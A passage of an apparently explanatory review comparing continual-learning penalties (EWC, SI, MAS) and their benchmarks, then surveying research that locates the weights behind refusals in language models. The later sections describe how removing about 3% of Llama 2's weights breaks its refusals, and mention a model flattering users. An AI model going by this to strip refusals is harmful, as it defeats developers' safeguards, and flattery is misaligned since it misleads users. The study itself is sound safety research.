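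EWC and MAS could give very different scores for behaviour about which a model is very sure. In the earlier example of a model that gives a label a probability of 0.99, the Fisher score was 0.0099. MAS gives 0.019 when applied to the probabilities and 9.2 when applied to the logit, which is 4.6. At a probability of 0.5, the Fisher score reaches its maximum of 0.25 and both versions of MAS give zero. For a refusal the model is almost certain to make, the logit version of MAS would therefore give strong protection where EWC gives very little.

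MAS needs no labels, so one can compute its scores on whatever inputs one most wants to protect. Aljundi and colleagues tested this by training a network on eight image tasks in turn, starting with flower recognition, and computing the scores from a single kind of flower. By the end, the network had lost 2% on that flower and 8% on the flower task as a whole. It also learned later tasks better, reaching 84% on the last one instead of 69%, because the penalty left more weights free. Two other kinds of flower gave similar results. In an experiment on matching images to facts, they computed the scores from seven facts about people playing sports. Retrieval accuracy for those facts stayed at 0.50 with MAS but fell to about 0.20 both with SI and with no protection.

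The effect was much smaller in a stricter control, which split the first task's test facts at random into two halves and computed the importance scores from one half at a time. Accuracy on the first half was 0.472 when the scores came from that half and 0.451 when they came from the other. MAS can favour a chosen subset, but the gain is small when the subset resembles the facts left out.

The paper also describes a local version of the method, which scores a connection by the average product of the activity at its two ends. This resembles Hebb's rule from neuroscience, in which connections between cells that fire together grow stronger. The local version is faster to compute, but its forgetting averaged 3%, compared with 1% for the full method.

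### Riemannian Walk

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) combined EWC and SI. Chaudhry and colleagues were concerned that the empirical Fisher score is close to zero at the end of training, so their method keeps a running average of it throughout training and adds a path score like SI's. SI divides the drop in loss by the squared distance that a weight has moved. Riemannian Walk divides it by the change in the network's output probabilities, measured by an approximation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A weight's path score is therefore high if a small change in the probabilities brought a large drop in loss. The method rescales both scores to lie between 0 and 1 before adding them.

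After each task it averages the old path scores with the new ones, which keeps the penalty from growing more and more rigid. The first task's share halves with every later task and is down to 1/32 after five. This is sensible for a series of equally important skills, but it would be a poor choice if the first task was learning good values.

The methods also differ in how much they store. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) ranks EWC first, since it keeps a separate penalty for each earlier task. SI comes second, merging the tasks after weighting them by distance moved, and MAS comes third, since it only adds up the scores. This ranking applies to the original EWC, not online EWC.

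### Three scores, one quantity

SI, MAS and EWC come from three different arguments, but Benzing showed that in practice they compute nearly the same thing. He argued that both SI and MAS approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

Researchers usually train with Adam, a form of gradient descent that divides each parameter's step by √v, where v is a running average of that parameter's squared slopes. SI adds up slope times step over training, and with Adam each term is roughly the squared slope divided by √v. When noise dominates, the sum is roughly proportional to v/√v, or √v. Since v is itself a rough estimate of the Fisher information, SI's score is close to the Fisher's square root. On this account, SI's score was meant to measure each weight's contribution to learning but mostly measures how noisy its slopes were.

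Benzing tested this by computing SI's sums with a second, independent minibatch, which removes the bias. He found that the bias was five to six times as large as the unbiased sums. He also found that SI's scores correlated almost perfectly with √v on the shuffled digits and at about 0.9 on the first of six photograph tasks. The correlation dropped on the later photograph tasks, which he traced to the penalty's influence on training, and it returned to nearly 1 when he weakened the penalty.

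He also built a version of SI that used only the noise. If the original explanation of why SI works were correct, this version should have been useless. The table gives average accuracy after training on all the tasks, with standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points.

| Importance score | Ten shuffled-digit tasks | Six photograph tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, noise only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
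| SI, bias removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| √v | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| √Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The noise alone does as well as SI or slightly better, and removing the bias lowers accuracy by one or two points. The unbiased version still works, and on the digits its accuracy is far closer to SI's than the 88% Benzing obtained with a uniform penalty. The original idea behind SI seems to give a usable measure of importance but not to account for all of SI's performance.

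His most persuasive test was of his prediction that larger minibatches would weaken SI because they have less noise. With 2,048 examples per step, SI's accuracy fell to 96.2% on the digits and 70.0% on the photographs. A score built directly from squared slopes, with a correction for the larger batch, held at 97.1% and 74.4%.

The square root depends on using Adam. With ordinary gradient descent, the same calculation gives a sum of squared slopes, which is closer to the Fisher information itself. With an optimiser that divided each step by v, every weight would get the same score. SI's scores also grow with the number of training steps, so Benzing suggests that SI may undervalue tasks that have little data or that a network learns quickly, though he did not test this.

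For MAS, the argument assumes a confident network. When one label has nearly all the probability, the sum of squared probabilities depends almost entirely on that label, and the MAS score is roughly the average size of the slope of the log-probability. The Fisher score is the average of the squared slope. If each weight's slopes follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average size is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square, so both scores rank the weights identically. The measured correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher score was about 0.9 on the digits and close to 1 on the photographs.

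Benzing found no clear theoretical reason to take the square root of the Fisher scores. He derived conditions under which the square root would be the right score, but his own networks did not quite meet them. Taking the square root narrows the gap between high and low scores. In the earlier example with Fisher scores of 10 and 0.1, the ratio shrinks from 100 to 10. If the strength of the penalty is then adjusted so that task A's loss still rises by 0.33, task B's loss ends at 1.94, compared with 1.67 for EWC. That is slightly worse, which fits the similar accuracies in the table. The narrower range of scores also allows a stronger penalty before training diverges.

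### How closely the scores agree

A separate measurement supports the unification. Kutalev (2022), in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights*, trained a small three-layer network on ten shuffled-digit tasks and compared the scores layer by layer after each one. MAS had a correlation above 0.8 with both the Fisher and SI, and the correlation between the Fisher and SI was above 0.75. Squaring the MAS scores brought them even closer to the Fisher, as expected if MAS approximates the Fisher's square root. Kutalev's Fisher formula, as written, squares the slope for the whole data set at once, which lets opposite slopes cancel, so these figures may not hold exactly for a carefully computed Fisher.

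Kutalev also tested a score he had proposed earlier, the total signal passing through a connection. Its correlation with the other scores was about 0.6 in the layers nearest the input and negative in the output layer. Even so, he reports that it prevents forgetting about as well as the others do.

The agreement between EWC, SI and MAS is good evidence that they measure the same property, how sensitive the network's output is to each weight. But if a score that correlates negatively with theirs in the output layer prevents forgetting comparably well, then preventing forgetting doesn't show that the high-scoring weights hold the skill. A network with spare capacity may be able to keep a skill under several different choices of which weights to protect. So if a penalty preserves a model's values, the weights it protected most are not necessarily the ones that carry those values. Benzing and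 Kutalev both worked with small image classifiers, and the scores may not agree in a large language model.

### What each method would need to protect values

None of these papers discusses values. The comparison that follows is an inference from how the algorithms work, not an experimental result.

EWC needs examples of the valued behaviour, which for a language model might be requests paired with the replies a developer wants. The true Fisher takes its labels from the model, so a developer could supply the requests alone and let the model write the replies. Aljundi and colleagues list EWC among the methods that can't use unlabelled data, but that is true only of the empirical Fisher. Nobody can sum over every possible reply, so the true Fisher's scores would come from a sample and would be noisy. Supplying ideal replies instead brings back the empirical Fisher's problem of vanishing scores.

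SI relies on running sums recorded during training, so a developer who did not keep them while the values formed would have to repeat that training. Aljundi and colleagues had this problem in image recognition. They left the large data set used to pretrain their network out of their task sequence because computing SI scores for it would have meant retraining from scratch. Anyone who downloads a finished model has the same problem with its values.

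If SI kept its sums only during the later stage of training, when a language model learns how to behave, it would miss part of what the model's values depend on. The model's concept of harm may sit largely in weights that earlier training on text set and the later stage hardly moves, and SI would give those weights low scores. SI better suits an agent like the one Byrnes describes, because that agent could keep the sums as it learns its value function.

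MAS needs only situations in which the values are active. A developer could collect requests that call for honesty, restraint or refusal without writing down the right responses. But MAS preserves whatever the model does in those situations, so if the model flatters users in some of them, the penalty protects the flattery too. EWC with the true Fisher has the same flaw. All three methods would also give high scores to weights that serve general abilities, such as grammar, since the model needs those to produce any reply.

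Aljundi and colleagues want MAS to keep updating its scores from the inputs a system receives in use, so that the system retains what it uses often and can forget the rest. Their example is a model for a fixed surveillance camera, which can safely forget viewing conditions it never encounters. This approach would protect values poorly, because an agent may go years without being offered a bribe, and scores computed from its daily work would give little weight to the parameters that would make it refuse one. The developer would have to deliberately choose the situations used to compute the scores, and include rare ones.

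## How much forgetting these methods prevent

On some benchmarks, EWC, SI and MAS come within a point or two of the accuracy of a network trained on all the tasks at once, but on others they do no better than a network with no protection. Most of the difference comes from how researchers set up the test.

### Digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on the shuffled digits, where ordinary training made the network forget the first task and a uniform penalty prevented it from learning the second. With EWC, the network learned each new shuffle and still read the old ones well, and its error grew only modestly over ten shuffles. Earlier attempts, which used careful tuning and standard remedies such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), had given reasonable results for two shuffles at most. The team also compared the Fisher scores of different tasks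 and found that two tasks that shuffled nearly the whole image depended on largely separate weights near the input. They shared weights only near the output, where both had to produce the same ten labels. Each new shuffle could therefore use weights that the old ones did not need.

The Atari test used ten games drawn at random from 19 that a network trained on a single game could play at human level. The agent played them in long stretches and returned to some several times. With EWC it learned to play several games, but its total score stayed below that of ten separately trained networks. Besides EWC, the agent had a store of recent play and a few separate parameters for each game, and a module that identified the game from the screen. Telling the agent the correct game improved the scores only modestly.

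Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a replication with the same title as the original paper, and added tasks with rotated digits. EWC again protected the first task best, sometimes with slightly worse performance on later ones. Networks forgot more with rotations of 0°, 40° and 90° than with 0°, 10° and 20°. Over ten shuffles, EWC clearly improved accuracy only on the first task. The researchers did not match the original accuracy and wondered whether the original results had depended on undisclosed training details.

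They also found a problem with the original ten-task design, which stopped training on a task once error across all the tasks so far began to rise. In the replication, this rule stopped training on most tasks after about two passes through the data, because the network was already forgetting earlier tasks. A λ of 1,000 worked best in trial runs, but the final experiments used 10,000 or 20,000. Very high values sometimes made training diverge, as the stability analysis by Lubana and colleagues would predict.

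### Knowing which task is in play

Suppose a network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Researchers can test it in three ways. In task-incremental learning, the easiest, they tell the network which pair a picture comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits and can have a separate set of outputs for each pair. In domain-incremental learning, the network does not know the pair but only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. In class-incremental learning, it has to name the digit, so it must also work out which pair the digit belongs to.

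*Three types of incremental learning* compares many methods in all three settings. The photographs in the table come from CIFAR-100, a set of 100 kinds of object, which the networks learned in ten groups of ten. "Learning without forgetting" trains the network to give the same outputs as its old copy on the new task's inputs. Replay here means keeping 100 old examples of each class. The figures are final accuracy in per cent.

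| Method | Digits, pair given | Digits, first or second | Digits, name it | Photos, group given | Photos, position in group | Photos, name it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| SI | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
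| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| All tasks at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

When the network is told which task it is doing, EWC and SI recover most of what ordinary training loses. This is less impressive than it looks, because splitting the same number of parameters into separate small networks, one for each task, rules out forgetting entirely and works slightly better than either penalty. The separate networks scored 99.6% on the digits and 76.8% on the photographs.

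When the network has to name the digit, both methods fail. An accuracy of 20% is what a network gets if it recognises only the last two digits it learned. Van de Ven and his co-authors suggest that a penalty preserves what the network learned about telling 0 from 1 and 2 from 3, but that the network never compared a 1 with a 2 in training. Replay allows that comparison by putting both digits in the same batch.

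The middle setting is closest to protecting values. A language model has to decide whether to be honest or whether to refuse in many different situations, and requests don't come labeled as tests of honesty. In this setting, the benefit of protection depends on the benchmark. EWC gained only three points on the paired digits. On the shuffled digits, *Three scenarios for continual learning* reports 94.3% accuracy for EWC and 95.3% for SI, compared with 78.5% without protection and 97.6% for training on all tasks together. The shuffled tasks share their labels and differ only in the arrangement of the input, so old and new tasks rarely require opposite changes to the same weights. The paired tasks often do, because the network must learn to give the same answer for a 0, a 2 and a 4, which look very different.

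Van de Ven and Tolias tried a wide range of values for λ, and the best ones for the paired digits were several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They suspected that the pairs were so easy to tell apart that the slopes, and therefore the Fisher scores, had almost vanished by the end of each task. They thought this was also why EWC had done badly on the same test in other papers.

### Replay with the same memory

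Comparisons between penalties and replay can be unfair, because replay uses memory to store old examples. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared the methods with equal memory. In its digit network, the anchor and importance scores that online EWC or SI needs take up the same space as about 1,100 images, or 4,400 images with simple compression.

With a buffer of 1,100 images, replay scored 95.2% in the first-or-second setting and 90.8% when the network had to name the digit. SI scored 64.8% and 19.7%, and online EWC 57.3% and 19.8%. The buffer stays the same size however many tasks there are, but each task's share of it shrinks as tasks are added. This partly answers Kirkpatrick and colleagues' objection that stored examples must grow with the number of tasks.

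Hsu and colleagues also found that simple methods matched EWC. A carefully tuned uniform penalty scored 66.0% in the first-or-second setting. It also equalled EWC on the shuffled digits, at about 91%, although Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found such a penalty too rigid there. Adagrad, an optimiser that divides each parameter's steps by the square root of its accumulated squared slopes, reached 92.0% on the shuffled digits with no penalty. Those accumulated squares are roughly a Fisher score, so Adagrad also slows change in parameters that earlier tasks used heavily. It needs no anchor, λ or known boundary between tasks.

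EWC does not always collapse when the network must name the class. In one test, Hsu and colleagues treated every digit under every shuffle as a separate class, for 100 in all. EWC scored 26.3% when the network gained new outputs as new classes arrived, and 91.9% when it had all 100 outputs from the start. Unprotected training rose from 14.0% to only 42.3% with the same change. On the paired digits the change made no difference, and EWC stayed at 19.8%.

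They then extended the series to 78 two-way tasks drawn from five image collections, telling the network which task it faced. The table gives average accuracy on all tasks learned so far for a simple fully connected network. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | After 11 tasks | After 41 tasks | After 78 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection (Adam) | 87.1% | 67.8% | 58.1% |
| Online EWC, best λ | 98.7% | 89.1% | 82.1% |
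| Online EWC, worst λ | 92.3% | 72.2% | 61.1% |
| SI, best strength | 98.6% | 88.8% | 80.5% |
| Adagrad | 96.1% | 85.0% | 77.9% |

EWC and SI prevent a lot of forgetting here, but accuracy keeps falling as the series gets longer. Some of the decline may come from harder tasks, since the five collections differ in difficulty. In a second network, of a type designed for images, online EWC with the worst λ scored 54.6%, below the 60.7% for no protection.

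### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by acting, so its behaviour determines which situations it sees, and it can forget how to handle those it stops reaching. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, using agents that already had useful skills before starting a new task. They compared EWC with two methods that preserve an agent's behaviour. Behavioural cloning stores situations from the earlier training and penalises the agent for acting differently in them than its old copy would. Kickstarting applies the same penalty in whatever situations the agent now meets. Both are behaviour constraints, which limit changes to the agent's outputs but not directly to its weights.

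The hardest test was NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The starting agent had learned by imitating a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points. It rarely got beyond the first level, so further training gave it little practice on deeper levels. Ordinary training made it worse, and it did not recover. Kickstarting raised its score to over 10,000, and behavioural cloning came second. EWC helped for a time on one of the deeper levels, but the agent's overall score fell after some training.

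In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first trained only on the seventh room and those after it, then had to play from the beginning. Behavioural cloning made it learn faster and score higher. EWC also made it learn faster, but its score levelled off lower. In the third test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one attempt. It had already learned the last two stages. With behavioural cloning, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. EWC did less well but clearly better than ordinary training, which was no better than starting from scratch.

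Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that EWC generally beats unprotected training and that the other methods consistently beat EWC. Kickstarting, their best method in NetHack, failed completely in the other two environments. The old agent had never learned the opening situations in those environments, so the penalty held the new agent to bad behaviour. Learning without forgetting also does poorly when the old behaviour isn't worth keeping. It scored 72.6% on the shuffled digits, worse than no protection, because the old network's responses to newly shuffled images were meaningless.

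In all three experiments, the researchers followed earlier practice and did not protect the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. In the agent that Byrnes describes, the critic is the value function, which would hold most of the agent's values. The results therefore concern preserving ways of acting and provide no evidence on whether EWC can keep a value function stable.

### A language model learning Lithuanian

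Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Full-Parameter Continual Pre-Training of Gemma2*, tested EWC on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They trained the model to predict Lithuanian web text and measured how its other abilities changed on seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and reading in English and Lithuanian.

Google has not released Gemma's training data, so the researchers could not compute importance scores from it. They instead used MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and computed the empirical Fisher from its correct answers. MMLU was also one of the seven benchmarks, so the result on it is a weak test. The other six give better evidence that the scores captured something general.

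The experiments used penalty strengths (λ) of 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹². Without a penalty, accuracy dropped sharply, including on school-level mathematics. The mathematics scores probably fell because the web text contained almost no mathematics at that level. Strengths between 10² and 10⁹ reduced the drop in accuracy on all seven English benchmarks, and those at the higher end of that range preserved accuracy on mathematics. Scores on five of the seven Lithuanian benchmarks ended higher than the original model's, probably because answering a science question in Lithuanian requires knowing both science and Lithuanian, and the penalty preserved the knowledge of science.

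At λ = 10¹² the model scored almost exactly as it had before training, which suggests that it had barely changed. Šliogeris and colleagues also had another Lithuanian model rate how natural Gemma's answers sounded, and fluency tended to worsen as λ rose. The whole experiment took 24 hours on eight processors, about four hours for each λ, so each setting seems to have had a single run. The experiment did not include replay. Good results over a ten-million-fold range of λ would reduce the need for tuning, but most of the values tested are a thousandfold apart, and the experiment covers one model learning one language.

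They changed every parameter, whereas developers often fine-tune large models with low-rank adapters. The original table of weights, W, stays fixed. Training adjusts two thin tables, B and A, and the model adds their product to W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 numbers instead of a million, but the product BA can still alter all million weights. Freezing W therefore does not protect what the model does. EWC extends to this case by penalising the product:

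(λ/2) Σ Fᵢⱼ (BA)ᵢⱼ²

where Fᵢⱼ is the score of the weight in row i and column j. The arithmetic suggests a difficulty, though. An adapter with 16,000 numbers can't set a million weights independently, so it can't always hold the important ones still and move the rest as the new task requires. The penalty may then cost more new learning than it would with every parameter free.

### Networks too stiff to learn

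Low forgetting alone does not show that a method works, because a network that never changes forgets nothing. Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn new tasks intransigence. The simplest way to detect it is to compare a protected network's accuracy on the new task with that of a network trained on the same task without a penalty.

Final accuracy can miss the problem if both networks get there eventually but one takes far longer. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, use a measure that includes speed. Their benchmark gives a simulated robot arm ten tasks, such as closing a window or placing an object on a shelf, and then the same ten again. The arm practises each one for a million steps. For task i, they compute

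FTᵢ = (AUCᵢ − AUCᵢᵇ) / (1 − AUCᵢᵇ)

AUCᵢ is the agent's average success rate while it trains on task i, and AUCᵢᵇ is the average for an agent that learns only that task from scratch. Forward transfer (FT) is positive when earlier learning helped and negative when the agent learned more slowly than one starting from scratch.

Suppose the beginner's success rate rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first half of training and then stays there, for an average of 0.75. An agent that reaches 1 after a quarter of training averages 0.875, for a transfer score of 0.5. A stiff agent that takes all of training to reach 1 averages 0.5, for a transfer score of −1. All three finish with a success rate of 1, so only the transfer score distinguishes them.

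Continual World measures forgetting separately, as the drop in success on a task between the end of training on it and the end of the whole series. An agent that stopped learning after the first task would have no forgetting but would fail every later task. The researchers also estimated how much transfer to expect from a method that remembered everything useful. They took the transfer to each task from the earlier task that helped it most, and the average over the series was 0.46. Many of the existing methods they tested controlled forgetting fairly well but struggled to beat simple baselines on transfer. Later researchers used a revised set of tasks because, as *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes, the original reward functions had faults. Scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

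Jhajj and Lin, in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, a workshop paper of December 2025, found signs of stiffness in a different kind of learner. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as a person and a place of birth. They trained a small model on about 272,000 facts in four batches, then tested it on filling in missing links. They scored it by the rank it gave the right answer, where 1 means that the right answer always came first and 0.5 that it typically came second. These were the results when each batch covered different relations.

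| Penalty | Forgetting | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.62% | 0.206 |
| λ = 0.1 | 10.44% | 0.229 |
| λ = 1 | 7.51% | 0.250 |
| λ = 10 | 6.85% | 0.242 |

The strongest penalty led to the least forgetting but did not produce the best model. Raising λ from 1 to 10 preserved some old facts but probably prevented the model from learning a larger number of new ones.

Jhajj and Lin also divided the facts into batches at random, so that each batch covered nearly all the relations. Forgetting was then only 2.81% without a penalty, and EWC raised it to 5.08%. This is probably because later batches gave the model more practice on the same relations, which helped it keep its old knowledge, and the penalty pulled it back toward an earlier, less practised state. Jhajj and Lin stress that EWC's forgetting rates were similar under both ways of dividing the facts, but for choosing a method it matters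 more that EWC increased forgetting when there was little to prevent.

Nearly all these researchers chose λ by trying several values and comparing the results after the later tasks. An agent that learns while in use can't do this, because its later tasks have not happened yet. Its developer would have to set λ in advance, and a poor guess can make the results much worse, as the wide gap between the best and worst settings in Hsu and colleagues' long series shows.

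### When penalties work and when replay works better

Penalties do well when the network knows which task it faces, or when new tasks can use weights that the old ones hardly need. Replay does better when new and old learning compete for the same weights, and much better when the network has to combine things learned at different times. Replay also did better in the comparison that gave the methods equal memory.

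Replay can still fail if the stored examples do not represent what the network needs to keep. Jhajj and Lin stored 500 facts from each batch, less than 1% of it, and replaying a random selection of them gave 13.78% forgetting, slightly worse than no protection and twice as much as with EWC. Adding EWC to a more selective form of replay gave 9.91%, still worse than EWC alone. Hsu and colleagues stored 1,100 images, just under 2% of the digits, and these were enough. The results probably differ because a hundred handwritten 7s look much like all the others, whereas a stored fact about one person does little to preserve facts about someone else.

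The strongest argument for a penalty is that the old data may be unavailable, as they were for Gemma. Some researchers instead train a second network to generate imitations of the old examples. In *Three types of incremental learning*, the basic version of this method reached 90.4% on naming digits but 9.7% on photographs, barely better than no protection. Language models already generate text, so they can produce their own examples, and Šliogeris and colleagues plan to combine this kind of replay with EWC.

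The size of language models also changes how the methods compare in memory use. For a model with 2 billion parameters, an anchor and a set of scores take about 16 gigabytes at the usual 32 bits per number. The same space holds about four million written examples of 4 kilobytes each. A developer who trained a model to behave well probably still has the training examples, and keeping a few thousand of them takes almost no space. Someone who downloads the finished model would have to write examples or have the model generate them.

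## Finding the weights that carry values

To protect digit recognition, Kirkpatrick and colleagues could compute importance scores from the digits themselves. There is no equally obvious data set for values, and a language model has no separate part that holds them, so researchers have tried several ways to find the weights involved. Most of this work concerns refusal.

### Scores from examples

The most direct way is to collect examples of the valued behaviour and score every weight on them, as EWC and MAS do. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, did this for refusals in two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They sent the smaller model 420 harmful requests, recorded its refusals and computed a score called SNIP, which other researchers had developed for shrinking networks by deleting weights they don't need:

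score(w) = average over examples of |w · ∂L/∂w|

Here w is a weight and L is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the refusal. Multiplying the slope of L by w estimates how much L would change if w were set to zero. The absolute value serves the same purpose as in MAS.

SNIP and the Fisher information can rank weights differently. Suppose one weight is 2 with a slope of 0.5 and another is 0.1 with a slope of 4. Their SNIP scores are 1 and 0.4, while the squared slopes that go into a Fisher score are 0.25 and 16. The larger weight has the higher SNIP score because deleting it would do more damage. But further training shifts weights rather than deleting them, and a shift of 0.1 changes L by about 0.05 for the large weight and 0.4 for the small one. The squared slope is therefore the better guide to which weights to protect.

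Wei and colleagues used a second pruning score, Wanda, which does not depend on the loss. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the signals that reach it, and so measures how much the layer's output would change without that weight.

Both scores had the same weakness. The weights that scored highest on refusals also served general ability, and without them the smaller model's average accuracy on six standard language tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. This is unsurprising, because a model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can turn it down. Wei and colleagues therefore computed SNIP scores a second time, on ordinary instructions and answers from which they had filtered out anything related to safety, and took the set difference:

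safety-critical weights = (top q% on refusals) − (top p% on ordinary instructions)

They ranked weights within each row of each weight table and searched over many values of p and q. The weights left over made up about 3% of the total. Damaging these weights removes most of the model's refusals but leaves much of its general ability intact.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, 3% is still about 210 million weights. Removing them is enough to break refusal, but refusal may also depend on many other weights, including those that the subtraction excluded from this set. Wei and colleagues tested only Llama 2 chat models, and they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained typical refusal phrases.

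They also compared their scores with probing, which trains a simple classifier on a component's activity to see what information that component contains. Probes on more than half of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads (components that pass information between words) distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. The set difference was still a better guide to what refusal depended on than the heads with the most accurate probes, since a component can carry information about harm without being the part that acts on it.

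Whether to subtract the general-ability weights depends on the purpose. Wei and colleagues wanted to explain why refusals break so easily, so they looked for weights that serve only safety. Someone who wants to protect refusals has a reason to keep the shared weights in the set, since changing them can damage both safety and general ability. But protecting them makes the network less able to learn new tasks, which are likely to need those weights too.

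The choice of loss matters as much as the choice of examples. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) aims to preserve refusals while training an adapter. It defines alignment-critical parameters as those whose disturbance has an outsized effect on refusals, but it computes the empirical Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task, so high values show what the new task depends on. Das and colleagues did find that movement along the high-scoring directions reduced refusals. That doesn't show the directions are specific to refusal, since moving a network along any direction to which it is very sensitive may damage many abilities at once.

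### Checkpoints, ablation and architecture

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the model learned how to behave shows which weights that training changed. Das and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2024), who found that safety training changes the weights very little relative to their size but sharply changes how the model processes unsafe requests. The size of a change is therefore a weak guide to its effect on behaviour.

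*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect directly. It builds hybrids of two checkpoints, in which each parameter has its own mixing value α between 0 and 1:

θ_hybrid = (1 − α) · θ_one + α · θ_other

The method learns a score for each parameter and uses the scores to choose a limited number of parameters to switch from one checkpoint to the other. A reward function grades the resulting hybrid model's replies, and training adjusts the scores based on the grades. If a behaviour can be graded, the method can be used to look for the parameters that changed it, so in principle it could be applied to honesty or flattery. Like SI with a pretrained network, it can't detect the importance of a weight that is the same in both checkpoints.

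Another approach is ablation, which means switching off part of a model and seeing what it can no longer do. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) gives the example of a neuron whose removal leaves a model unable to name a country's capital, which implies that the neuron helped with the task. Testing billions of parameters one at a time would take too long, so researchers often train a mask that marks each parameter as important or unimportant. Setting a neuron to zero is also a questionable way to switch it off. If the neuron is rarely at zero in normal use, the rest of the network receives a signal it has never learned to handle, and the resulting damage may be poor evidence of what the neuron does.

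For an agent like the one Byrnes describes, the designer can choose parameters by architecture and protect all those in the value function. This requires no examples or scores, does not depend on anyone's list of good behaviours, and leaves the world model's concepts free to change. The designer would lose part of this advantage if the value function and the world model shared layers to save computation, because it would then be unclear which weights in those layers carry values, as it is in a language model.

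### Three tests for a safety region

If refusal depends on a particular set of weights, different sets of harmful requests should lead researchers to roughly the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, proposed three tests for any claimed "safety region":

- Reliability: changing or constraining the region should change how the model responds to safety-related requests.
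- Locality: doing so should leave the model's other abilities alone.
- Convergent identifiability: the method should find the same region whichever safety data set it uses.

Li and colleagues found that earlier researchers had tested reliability and locality to some extent but had not tested convergence. They took four published methods and ran each on ten data sets of harmful requests. Nine of the ten were samples from a single large collection, and the tenth was the data set from the method's original paper. They measured overlap as the number of components that appeared in all ten regions divided by the number that appeared in at least one, so a score of 1 would mean the ten regions were identical.

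SNIP and Wanda, the scores that Wei and colleagues used, identify individual weights. SafeNeuron identifies neurons, meaning whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. It measures how much the model's internal signals change when each neuron is removed and keeps the neurons that matter for every harmful request. NLSR trains an adapter to make a model extra safe, then selects the largest entries in the adapter's two matrices. SafeLayer identifies a block of neighbouring layers. The ranges below cover three or four models for each method and, for SNIP and Wanda, several region sizes.

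| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after removing general-ability components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Adapter weight | 0.39–0.45, and 0.01 on one model | 0.08–0.09, and 0.001 on one model |
| SafeLayer | Layer | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

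Two random subsets that each contain 1% of the weights would, on average, share 0.01% of all weights and together cover 1.99%, giving an overlap of about 0.005. Ten random subsets of that size would almost certainly have no weight in common. Even SNIP's lowest overlap is far above chance, so the methods are detecting a real pattern. But a region that changes this much with the data is a poor candidate for a fixed location of safety.

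Overlap across ten regions at once can also be low even when the regions share most of their weights. For SNIP's top 1% of weights in the smaller Llama 2 model, the overlap was 0.29. If every weight outside the common core appeared in only one region, about 80% of each region would be common to all ten. At the other extreme, where every weight outside the core appeared in nine regions, the core would be only about 31% of each. In either case, all ten regions together contain less than 3% of the model's weights. Someone who wanted to protect refusals could therefore protect all ten regions and leave more than 97% of the weights free to change. Li and colleagues did not test whether that works, and data from new sources would enlarge the set of weights to protect.

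Some of the differences between methods probably come from how each calculates its scores. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input signals. The weight's size is the same for every data set, so large weights tend to score highly whatever the requests are about, which accounts for part of Wanda's high overlap. NLSR's near-zero overlap on one model may also have a technical cause, because many different pairs of adapter tables have the same product, so two adapters can do the same thing with their large entries in different places.

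A cut-off at the top 1% also exaggerates instability. A weight just inside the cut-off on one data set and just outside it on another counts as a disagreement, even if its score hardly changed. EWC uses the scores themselves, so a small change in a score changes the penalty only slightly.

Removing general-ability components lowered the overlap in every case. Li and colleagues show why this matters with SafeNeuron on Llama 3. They added the data sets one at a time. When a sample from the large collection came last, the overlap seemed to settle, and that addition lowered it by only 3.3%. When the original paper's data set came last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%. The nine samples were almost identical in meaning, so their agreement was weak evidence of a stable region.

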